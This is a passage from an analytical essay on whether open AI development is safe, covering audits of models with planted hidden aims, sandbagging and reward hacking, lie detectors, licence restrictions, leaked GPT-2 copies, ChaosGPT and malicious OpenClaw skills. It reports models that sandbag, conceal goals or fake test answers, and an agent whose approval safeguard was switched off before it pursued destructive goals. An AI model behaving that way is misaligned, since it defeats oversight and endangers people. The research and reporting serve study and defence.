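Retraining was still useful as a repair. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, although it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Ordinary code review has no close equivalent, because a programmer usually has to find a bug before fixing it. Retraining requires permission to modify the model, which anyone who has downloaded the weights already has.

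### Does reading the internals help?

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which they could run many times with different tools. It had ten guesses at each model's planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse, and they lowered the investigator's score by almost four percentage points on average on the variants most strongly trained against confession.

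One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. For one group of models that argued against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. Two tools that only sampled text raised it to 15. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, a strong clue that the model faked solutions by writing in the expected test answers, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it.

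These results don't mean that an API is enough, because the best text-based tool makes the model continue raw text outside the normal chat format. A company's API doesn't have to allow that, but anyone with the weights can always do it.

The results also varied with how the researchers planted the behaviour. Average success was 51.3% for models that learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Someone auditing a real system would not know which kind of model, if either, it resembled.

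Test models can be misleading in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities or makes its reasoning read unnaturally. In one set of 19 test models, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words worked better on models that had kept more of their original ability, as measured by a general-knowledge test (correlation 0.76). Some poor interpretability results may therefore come from damaged test models. Results can also look too good, because some training methods leave traces that make the planted behaviour too easy to find. Wang and colleagues list the 2025 game among the studies that reported only how well the behaviour had taken hold, so its published checks don't show how natural that model was.

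*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by themselves.

### What downloadable models made possible

Almost all of this follow-up work used models that anyone can download, because researchers needed to retrain them, measure their internal activity and share the results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep a secret, such as a forbidden word, and releases them as a public test for auditing methods.

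The best example for defenders of openness comes from models that conceal information without an auditor having trained them to do so for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. On 90 test questions, several techniques drew out more true information, though none eliminated false answers. When the researchers asked a model to judge its own answers, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

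A developer that trains its model to censor political topics has little reason to invite outsiders to study the censorship, but outsiders could study it uninvited because they had the weights. This is much the kind of accountability Hibbard hoped for, and it is stronger evidence for public release than the planted-aim games, which a company could have run in private. But the researchers knew which subjects to ask about and could check the answers against established facts, while reviewers of an AGI with an unknown aim would have neither advantage.

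### Deep access without public release

Someone who accepts all this can still oppose publishing the weights of a very capable model. Trusted auditors could instead examine the weights, data and training record on the developer's premises, much as the LessWrong critic wanted for source code in 2010.

Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence that auditors may not need the full weights. They trained small detectors to distinguish lies from honest replies by four downloadable models, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example replies but no access to internal layers, the detectors averaged 0.90. With access to the internal layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.92 using only 100 replies and 0.98 using 3,000. Adding deeper layers improved the scores by almost nothing. A company could therefore give auditors the activity from that one layer and keep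 the rest of the model private.

The same detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors had overfitted to the lies in their training data. Human code reviewers had the same trouble with unfamiliar flaws, and deep access to a model does not remove it.

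An auditor working through a company's systems also has to trust that the company is giving real answers. In tests on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, but internal activity made the substitution easier to detect. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid this problem, although the downloaded version may differ from the one the company runs for customers.

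The arrangement is still much better in theory than in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to internal activity, source code, training data and companies' own test results as "currently highly limited" and dependent on what developers choose to allow. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Terms like these give a company a lot of control over what auditors can find. Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of a chosen elite applies here, but would apply less if a regulator or court chose the auditors and set the terms.

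*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Public use of a closed model provides some of this benefit, because users can report strange behaviour without having the weights.

Deep private access therefore seems the better way to review the most dangerous models, provided that auditors actually get it. Researchers still need open models to develop and check their methods, but the models in these experiments were well behind the best of their day. Developers could publish weaker models with their full training data, as a few research groups already do, and keep the strongest ones for auditors.

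### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would compare the arrangements people disagree about. One set of teams would have only API access, another would have the weights, and a third would have the weights, training data and training record under supervision. A large public group would also get the weights. All of them would examine the same models, including some with no hidden aims, and the organisers would count both the hidden aims they found and the false alarms.

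An experiment comparing two kinds of access to a model would need far more than four teams. If 75% of teams with one kind of access would find the model's aim and 25% with the other, the experiment would need about fifteen teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Using AI investigators would make this affordable, though they may not use evidence as well as people do.

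The aims should also be hard to discover through conversation. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts according to a hidden rule, and designed the test so that conversation alone would not reveal the rule. An investigator has to predict the model's decisions in new cases. This isolates the value of looking inside the model, but a rule about ten facts is very different from an AGI's goals. The organisers should therefore add models with faults that arose in ordinary training and that their developers discovered later but had not made public.

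If the public group found faults that the supervised teams missed, without many more false alarms, the review argument for releasing weights would be much stronger. If the supervised teams did as well or better, reviewers would not need a public release, and the case for one would depend on Hibbard's other arguments about power and accountability.

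## Whether community norms and licences bind people who hold a copy

A reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw in source code or a trained model still has to persuade somebody to stop. A volunteer project cannot give orders, so its members enforce their rules by withholding things a developer wants.

### What a community can withhold

A maintainer can reject a contributor's changes or cancel their right to edit the official version. Other members can stop answering their questions and fixing their bugs, or criticise them in public, which may lose them collaborators or a job. A code-hosting company can delete the contributor's page, and a funder can stop paying them.

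Community penalties work well on people who want to stay in the project. Someone who has forked it already has the code, and can keep copying improvements from the original for as long as it remains public. Losing the community's help matters only if they can't do the work without it, and criticism matters only if they use their real name and care what the group thinks. If one host bans them, they can move to another or use a file-sharing network. Withholding money or computing time has more effect when the work needs a supercomputer, because the machine's owner can refuse access to someone who has all the code.

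Most open-source licences cover the code but not trademarks, so the original team usually keeps the rights to the project's name and can require anyone who forks the code to use a different name. This stops users from confusing the two programs, but it doesn't protect people harmed by the renamed one.

### SIAI's warnings to Goertzel

The early AGI community tried persuasion on one of its own members, Goertzel. In January 2005, weeks after he appealed for help in funding Novamente, Yudkowsky wrote that if it ever succeeded, "we all die", and that he would already be working for Goertzel if he didn't believe this. Yet Goertzel had earlier drafted a goal for the system, MaximizeFriendliness, which he described in *Novamente goal system* as very close to Yudkowsky's concept of Friendliness.

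Yudkowsky's warning did not stop the work, and two years later SIAI made Goertzel its director of research. Yudkowsky later said that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". When someone asked how much of this was confidence in the other's thinking and how much was a belief that he would fail, the answer was "Wholly perceived impotence." SIAI could therefore tolerate a project it considered deadly because it did not expect the project to succeed. Waiting for signs of success is a problem because a successful developer needs other people's approval much less.

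In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel estimated that 33 people could build an AGI "toddler" in about five years for $25 million, or perhaps $10 million outside the United States. Hostile blog comments followed. One anonymous commenter was glad that he didn't have the money, because nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI. Another calculated that accepting even a 0.1% chance of killing six billion people was equivalent to killing six million, and compared it to the Holocaust.

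Somebody replied that about 50 million people die every year, so an AI that prevented half of those deaths would still do more good than harm. This treats the choice as one between building the AGI now and never building it. If the AGI would save 25 million lives a year, delaying it by a year to make it safer is worthwhile when the delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, counting only people alive at the time. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction worthwhile. Nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate changes that small.

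Goertzel answered that such reactions would "never inhibit me from doing AGI work", though they would certainly make him less willing to blog about it. Public shaming could therefore reduce the openness that outside reviewers need, but it would not stop the project.

Goertzel acknowledged in the same discussion that OpenCog had progressed more slowly in 2009 than in 2008, because SIAI's funding had ended and fewer of Novamente's commercial contracts involved OpenCog. But he did not suggest that SIAI had stopped funding the project over safety concerns, and he had nearly secured enough money from elsewhere for a handful of full-time staff. Students at Xiamen University in China were also working on the system. The unilateralist's curse applies to donors here, since one cautious funder can slow a project, but stopping it requires every other funder to refuse as well.

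### Why Goertzel continued

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He rejected what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Since he could not find the argument written down, Goertzel reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
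- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
- A hard takeoff from a design without a safety proof would probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He intended to choose a Friendly-looking goal system, give the AGI a roughly human-like architecture, and raise it among people. He also thought human values were robust. They have changed throughout history, and he expected that if some were lost, related ones would develop from the rest.

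His reply about random minds is good, but the second premise concerns near misses, and a developer who aims for a good goal can still miss. He had little more to say about near misses than his own intuition that values recover.

Goertzel also saw a downside to stopping AGI development, because AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other new technologies. He did not expect the rest of the world to halt either. He wanted to learn about AGI ethics from weak systems, as he and Pitt recommended in 2012, starting with artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids. People could then decide whether to go further, unless a hard takeoff began from one of those early systems, as his critics feared.

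Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, debated Goertzel in early 2012 (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Goertzel said he would give up the work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but if it was only his intuition against somebody else's, he would follow his own. He complained that SIAI's supporters claimed disaster was almost certain, then, when questioned, said only that the risk was above zero. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

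Muehlhauser hoped that a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom would help. That book, *Superintelligence* (2014), made the case at length, and Goertzel published a critical response the following year.

In this history, even a small community did not agree on which designs were dangerous. Goertzel had debated these questions with Yudkowsky for years, on mailing lists and in person, and had discussed them with Michael Vassar, Muehlhauser's predecessor. They had friends in common, attended the same conferences and shared many hopes for the future. But Goertzel wanted his critics to show that AGI would probably be deadly, while they wanted him to prove it safe, and neither side could do what the other asked. Nobody was in a position to decide who had the burden of proof, so the work continued.

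### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A licence's conditions apply to every copy and a court can enforce them, so a licence looks like a stronger tool than community norms. But a licence that forbids harmful uses does not count as open source, because the sixth clause of the Open Source Definition prohibits restrictions on any field of use, with business and genetic research as examples.

The Open Source Definition bars licences from restricting what a program is used for, mainly to keep commercial users in the community. Without this rule, users of a program that combines code from hundreds of projects could have to obey every author's list of forbidden activities. Bruce Perens, the definition's main author, gave the example of a circuit-design program that the University of California, Berkeley, released under a licence barring the South African police from using it. The restriction made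 sense under apartheid, but people who had built on that version still had to pass it on after apartheid ended.

Two developers challenged the rule in 2006. Their program, GPU, let ordinary computers on a file-sharing network pool their processors into a makeshift supercomputer (Gasperson 2006, *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU*). Such a machine has obvious military uses in cryptography and nuclear simulation, according to Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?*. The developers took the GPL, the copyleft licence that Linux uses, and added a version of Asimov's First Law. The addition barred anyone from modifying or running the program to harm a human being, or from allowing harm "through inaction".

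The developers admitted that the clause conflicted with the Open Source Definition. Tiziano Mengotti, who had pushed for it, told Gasperson that amateur radio operators have a rule against commercial use and that almost all of them obey it. But that rule is easier to enforce than the clause, because governments license radio operators individually and can revoke their licences, and other operators can hear violations. A military laboratory could run GPU without anyone outside noticing.

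Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, opposed using licences to control what people do with software, but thought the clause had enough content that nobody could dismiss it as legally void. Russ Nelson of the Open Source Initiative sympathised as a pacifist. He said that people who feel strongly about war sometimes do things they know will be ineffective, to make clear that they won't support it. Even GPU's other developer, Rene Tegel, wasn't sure the clause belonged in a licence.

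Licence terms against harm were also difficult to word. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (2006) suggested that a programmer who put the code in a pacemaker would violate the terms if a bug made the pacemaker fail. A general rule against harm covers accidents and leaves people to argue over what counts as harm, while a precise rule leaves gaps.

AI developers were considering the idea within months. In January 2007 one wrote to the Open Source Initiative's licensing list about a "cognitive framework" already in use in robotics. His partners were worried about misuse, and he asked in *non-military use license* (gilemon, 2007) whether a licence could keep the code from the military industry and what had become of GPU's attempt. These developers wanted to publish their work and still have a say in how it was used, which the standard open-source licences don't allow.

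Even a well-written licence restriction is effective only if the copyright holder can enforce it. The holder must discover the violation, identify the violator, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign army or an anonymous hobbyist. Damages are also useless if the violation is the launch of an AGI that nobody can stop.

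### Responsible-AI licences and Llama

Licences that restrict use became common once developers began releasing large models. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, published its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License. The licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to impose the same restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence that August.

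Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take back the model.

A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The prohibition presumably mattered to those contractors, who have lawyers and sign agreements with Meta, but it did not stop the researchers whom many Americans would most have wanted to stop. The report concerned an old and fairly weak model, and there is no good evidence that the tool did any damage.

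### The copies of GPT-2

Researchers' informal norms had a clearer test in 2019. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. Other researchers knew roughly how the model worked, so anyone with the skill and enough computing power could try to build a copy.

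Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version of the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had withheld, and announced in June 2019 that he would release it. He changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He did not think this model was very dangerous, but a later one might be, and he wanted laboratories to be able to withhold a model without a stranger immediately undoing the decision. This is probably the best example of a norm influencing someone who held a copy, since nobody could have stopped Leahy from releasing his.

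In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own version. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000. They argued that since people like them could reproduce the model, withholding it gave little protection, and that publishing would help others study and detect its output. OpenAI released the original in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far.

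Leahy's restraint therefore kept a large GPT-2 model from the public for about two months at most. His copy also performed less well than OpenAI's, so the public lost less from his withholding it than it first appeared. The Brown researchers published because they disagreed about the benefits of doing so, as Goertzel had disagreed with SIAI, not because they were hostile or careless. Their decision made a large model public regardless of what others had chosen.

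### GPT-4chan and ChaosGPT

Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published language models openly. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained the group's model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post about 15,000 messages on the same board in a day, and explained the experiment in a video afterwards.

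Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what Kilcher had done, and Hugging Face, where he had published GPT-4chan, blocked further downloads. By then the bots had finished posting and people had downloaded copies. These responses made the model harder to find and probably warned other researchers who care about their reputations. They could not protect the board's users, who learned about the experiment too late to object.

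In April 2023, an anonymous user made a program called ChaosGPT from Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that breaks a goal into steps and uses a language model to carry them out. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity. Auto-GPT normally required the user's approval before each step, but its "continuous mode" removed that requirement. The user turned this mode on even though the developers had warned in the documentation that it was potentially dangerous.

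ChaosGPT searched for information about powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended its account. It did no known harm because it was incompetent. The user who ran it had no reputation at stake and may have wanted disapproval because it brought an audience. Social norms have little force against someone like that. But the program depended on OpenAI's models, which it reached over the internet, so OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing one account.

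### OpenClaw

By 2026 open-source agents were far more useful, and much of that protection was optional. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that Peter Steinberger launched in 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can read files, send messages and execute commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, it can use a company's model online or run entirely offline with a downloaded one. A model provider can't cut off an offline user by closing an account.

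Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", folders of instructions and scripts downloadable from ClawHub, the project's official registry. Early in February 2026, the security researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills there. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and tricked users into installing software that stole their passwords and keys. One account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. McCarty contacted the team several times, and Steinberger said he had too much to do to address the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Most of the skills were still available at the time.

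This was an easier test than stopping a fork, because the maintainers could delete any skill from the registry and nobody disputed that stealing passwords was wrong. But the project did not review skills before publication, and the signs users relied on were easy to manipulate. As a demonstration, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly had uploaded a skill with a backdoor and inflated its popularity, and many people downloaded it. According to TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw*, real attackers' skills briefly reached ClawHub's front page.

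The project did respond to criticism, and O'Reilly became its security adviser. After another audit found that 341 of 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious, ClawHub added automatic scanning and a way to report suspicious skills, according to jessicar's *Abuse of AI agents*. But in June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole information from Macs. Version 2.0 arrived in August with a sandbox, which confines untrusted code to limit the damage it can do, but the developers left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

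Outside companies with something to withhold got quicker results. Anthropic asked Steinberger to change the program's original name, Clawdbot, and he did, though attackers then used the discarded names to pass off fake versions. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*, an article that also promotes a paid hosting service, reports that Meta banned OpenClaw from work devices and warned employees they could lose their jobs for installing it. It also reports that Google closed the accounts of users who had overloaded one of its services. These sanctions only affect people who want a job at Meta or an account with Google, so they don't stop somebody from running one of the project's 44,000 forks at home with a downloaded model.

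### What would show that norms bind

The public record somewhat understates the effect of norms, because a person who decides privately not to publish something leaves no record of the decision. Leahy's case is known only because he had announced his plans. A fairer study would list the groups able to copy a withheld model on the day its developer announces it, then interview them a year later. If most had the means and a reason to publish but chose not to because of the norm, that would be good evidence that norms can delay a release.

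To test whether norms bind people who already hold a copy, researchers would need a rule that is slightly inconvenient to follow but harmless to break. A hosting company could ask a random half of the people who download a model to keep a visible label on anything they make with it, and ask nothing of the rest. Researchers would then search for modified versions, including those on other sites, and compare how many in each group kept the label. Anonymous users with nothing to lose would be the most informative cases, since reputation can't explain their behaviour.

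A good result would justify relying on norms for harms that people can absorb. If 99.9% of the holders of 44,000 copies obeyed a rule, 44 would break it, and a community can often cope with 44 spammers. The standard is much higher for an AGI that a single person could launch with disastrous results. To keep the chance of any violation among 44,000 independent holders below 5%, each holder's chance of breaking the norm would have to be less than about one in 860,000. By a common statistical rule, if nobody in a sample of *n* people breaks a norm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Researchers would therefore have to watch some 2.6 million holders and see no violations before they could be reasonably confident that the norm was strong enough.

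## Whether careful developers can stay ahead of a defector

If thousands of people hold a copy of an AGI, some of them will probably break any rule that came with it. Defenders of open development replied that a reckless fork does irreversible harm only if it becomes powerful before anyone can stop it. They expected careful developers to have better systems by the time a fork became that powerful.

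### Why the defenders expected to win

Hibbard raised the defector objection himself in 2008, under the heading "Cautions". He replied that benign and competent people should outcompete defectors, and that "good guy" AIs should take on the job of stopping "bad guy" AIs. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy, since democracies led the world in science. He also thought democratic governments would win a race based on an open design if they had time to respond, because they controlled far more technology than any other institution.

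He thought careful developers would have enough time. He expected people to get used to weaker AIs first, in voice interfaces and household robots, and to start a serious political debate. Even after the first human-level AI, he thought years or decades might pass before intelligence rose explosively, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world.

Governments have not taken the role he assigned them. Companies built the leading models of 2026, and the strongest models that anyone can download come from China.

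Hibbard also rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, though he agreed that secrecy had arguably helped with those. Such weapons only kill, so the people who control them have good reasons not to use them, but a small group with a secret AI could use it selfishly without destroying anything it wanted to own. He added that people can use AI to prevent others from developing AI, which is much less true of a bomb. This makes his "good guy" AIs plausible, but a defector who got ahead could use the same power to keep everyone else from catching up.

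By 2016, Hibbard's argument relied more on the cost of computing. He believed that only a few institutions could afford the computers for the first human-level AI, and that whichever succeeded would already be using them fairly efficiently, so neither the amount of hardware nor its efficiency could then grow explosively. He also thought such a system would be hard to hide, so governments backed by public opinion could detect and stop secret projects, with help from AI. He expected early systems to earn money that paid for more intelligence, and a few large systems to shape the world rather than many evenly matched ones.

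His most unusual evidence came from mammal brains, in which the number of steps between neurons stays at about 2.6 across a ten-thousandfold range of volume, while the number of connections per neuron rises with size. In a simple random network, the number of steps is roughly ln *N* / ln *k*, where *N* is the number of neurons and *k* is the number of connections per neuron. By that formula, a brain with ten times as many neurons needs about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, or 24 times as many in total, to keep the number of steps at 2.6. Larger brains therefore need disproportionately more connections, but this sets no limit on their size, and an artificial network doesn't have to be wired like a mammal's brain.

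Goertzel and Pitt's argument relied on potential defectors lacking skill. Anyone can already read about many dangerous technologies, and there are many terrorist groups, yet these groups make little use of what is public. Goertzel and Pitt thought the reason was social, since people who join such groups rarely have the skill to turn published knowledge into a working system. They admitted that nobody could calculate how strong this effect is, or say how safe the world is now.

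They also hoped that AGIs would correct one another, but conceded that this would not help if one had a hard takeoff and changed its ethics along the way, though the others might still respond in time if that AGI could not easily seize their resources. For a version of OpenCog spread across volunteers' computers, they were reassured by Bitcoin and the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which keep working as long as most participants follow the rules.

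The defenders contradicted each other on whether AGI development could be detected. Goertzel and Pitt thought that monitoring it would be "next to impossible" once its value was obvious. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its physical effects, but an AI programme produces no comparable signal. Both views may be partly right, because a large training run needs a data centre, which others might detect, while a downloaded copy may need much less.

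### Sandberg's eight scenarios

These arguments depend on how AI develops. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, had set out the possibilities on the extropians list in August 2003. In *Re: Is this safe/prudent ?*, he combined three yes-or-no assumptions about whether an AI can rapidly improve itself, whether the first self-improving program, or "seed", is very complex (a high threshold), and whether the result has a large effect on the world.

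| Scenario | Rapid self-improvement | High threshold | Effect | What Sandberg expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Small | AI develops slowly and never becomes very smart |
| 2 | No | No | Large | Superintelligence is possible but needs a broad research base |
| 3 and 4 | No | Yes | Small or large | Any real progress takes a huge push, which is hard to justify |
| 5 and 6 | Yes | No | Small or large | Small groups can succeed, though large projects have an advantage |
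| 7 and 8 | Yes | Yes | Small or large | Amateurs are unlikely to succeed, and the large projects win |

Sandberg then changed the effect column to mean how powerful AI is believed to be, because belief determines policy. If officials came to think that a powerful seed was easy to build, he expected them to treat amateur AI researchers like people making biological weapons at home, with "marines kicking in doors". He most feared that governments would slowly set up one large central project while the threshold was low, and that someone else would launch first.

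He thought that sharing source code made sense if AI was almost certainly safe or would disrupt the world only slightly. If the threshold was high, sharing would hardly matter, except that knowledgeable people could criticise the design. Hibbard's 2016 defence is close to this last case.

However, publishing can lower the threshold. Sandberg measured it by the complexity of the seed, but someone who downloads a finished seed needs only the computing power and skill to run it. Hibbard's argument therefore holds only if an AGI is expensive to operate as well as to create.

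### How openness narrows the leader's margin

Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness would be dangerous even if the most careful team was in front. When everybody has the same algorithms or source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. A leader who slows down is then likely to lose the lead.

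He imagined a control method that developers can add only once the rest of the AI works, and that takes six months to design, install and test. A team with a two-year lead could do this work and still finish first, but in a close race, a team that skipped the work would overtake it. A large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one such team. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less effective, for instance if a safe version runs a hundred times slower.

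Openness may also help small groups more than Hibbard expected. If every developer works in secret and has to discover everything alone, large organisations have an overwhelming advantage. Bostrom thought that if all the ideas but the last were public and hardware was plentiful, a group's chance of finding that last idea might be roughly proportional to its size. A thousand people working alone would then have about the same combined chance as a laboratory with a thousand staff.

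Bostrom was also sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Copies of the same open design may all have the same flaw. Even if the AIs differ, they may not act in human interests. He noted that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once existed. He suggested that if a balance between AIs were useful, one developer could arrange it better by building them all with equal abilities.

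He supported some kinds of openness. He thought developers could fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, since tests of ability give clearer feedback, so outside critics might help more with safety than with ability. He thought publishing safety techniques was clearly good. Publishing code early might also do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. A developer could start open and close later, as OpenAI did, but then nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

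### A race between teams that all fear disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the effect of competition into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first AI, and whoever finishes first decides the outcome. The model has four quantities besides the number of teams, *n*:

- **Capability**, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
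- **Safety**, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The maximum**, *μ*, shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

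Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance *s* − Δ of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a chance *s* of an outcome worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. It prefers defeat as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. When enmity is 1, this limit equals its lead.

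The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

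Suppose two closed projects know only their own capabilities and face a 33% chance of disaster. If they publish, three more teams join and every team can see the others' capabilities, which raises the chance to 67%. Shared code probably also makes the teams more alike, and if that lowers *μ* to 1, the chance rises to 83%.

Openness could also make the teams less hostile. Bostrom suggested that developers who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. If there are five teams and enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster drops to 27% with *μ* = 2, slightly lower than before publication, and to 45% with *μ* = 1. In the model, openness therefore reduces the risk if it builds enough trust. A promise to share profits could build the same trust without adding teams.

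Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increased the danger. Teams were always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. This is a problem for Hibbard's proposal that everyone should know what AI projects are doing. However, when skill and enmity are both low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.

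Every team in this model considers a disaster the worst possible outcome, so none is a defector, and the danger comes from competition alone. If one of two teams is completely careful and the other takes no precautions, the careful team must be more than 1 ahead in capability to win. That happens 12.5% of the time when *μ* = 2 and about 40% of the time when *μ* = 10, where skill matters much more. Hibbard's hope that competent people will outcompete reckless ones is reasonable only if recklessness saves little time.

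The model's largest assumption is that the first AI determines the final outcome. If progress is gradual, a careless winner gets only a temporary advantage, and others can learn from its accidents. The model also assumes that teams choose their precautions once and cannot negotiate or respond to each other.

### When rivals can agree to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops that last restriction. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of AI that is safe. If the danger is moderate, two outcomes are stable, one where both firms race and one where both hold back. Faster safety research favours holding back, but even research that moves almost as fast as development doesn't rule out a race. A careful leader may therefore be able to pause without losing if its one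 rival also expects to pause. Open code would bring in more rivals, and each of them would need to expect to pause too.

Openness about progress looks better in this setting. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found in a similar two-firm model that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a slower pace. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. Firms that can respond to each other need to see whether the other is keeping to the slower pace, but they can show this by reporting test results and plans without publishing any code.

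The simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how likely disaster must be before safety is the better choice. Two players who always develop safely can each expect 59 points. A player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent can expect 121.6 points if there is no disaster, and leaves the opponent with 5.4. A player who only wants to win could therefore do better by being unsafe against a safe opponent unless the chance of disaster is above about 51%. Between 51% and 92%, mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable. Above 92%, safety is the better choice whatever the other player does.

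### How far behind the followers are

The best current measure of a leader's margin is the lag between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on the index.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's running list of findings,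 *Open-weight models*, has the newest figures.

| What was compared | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
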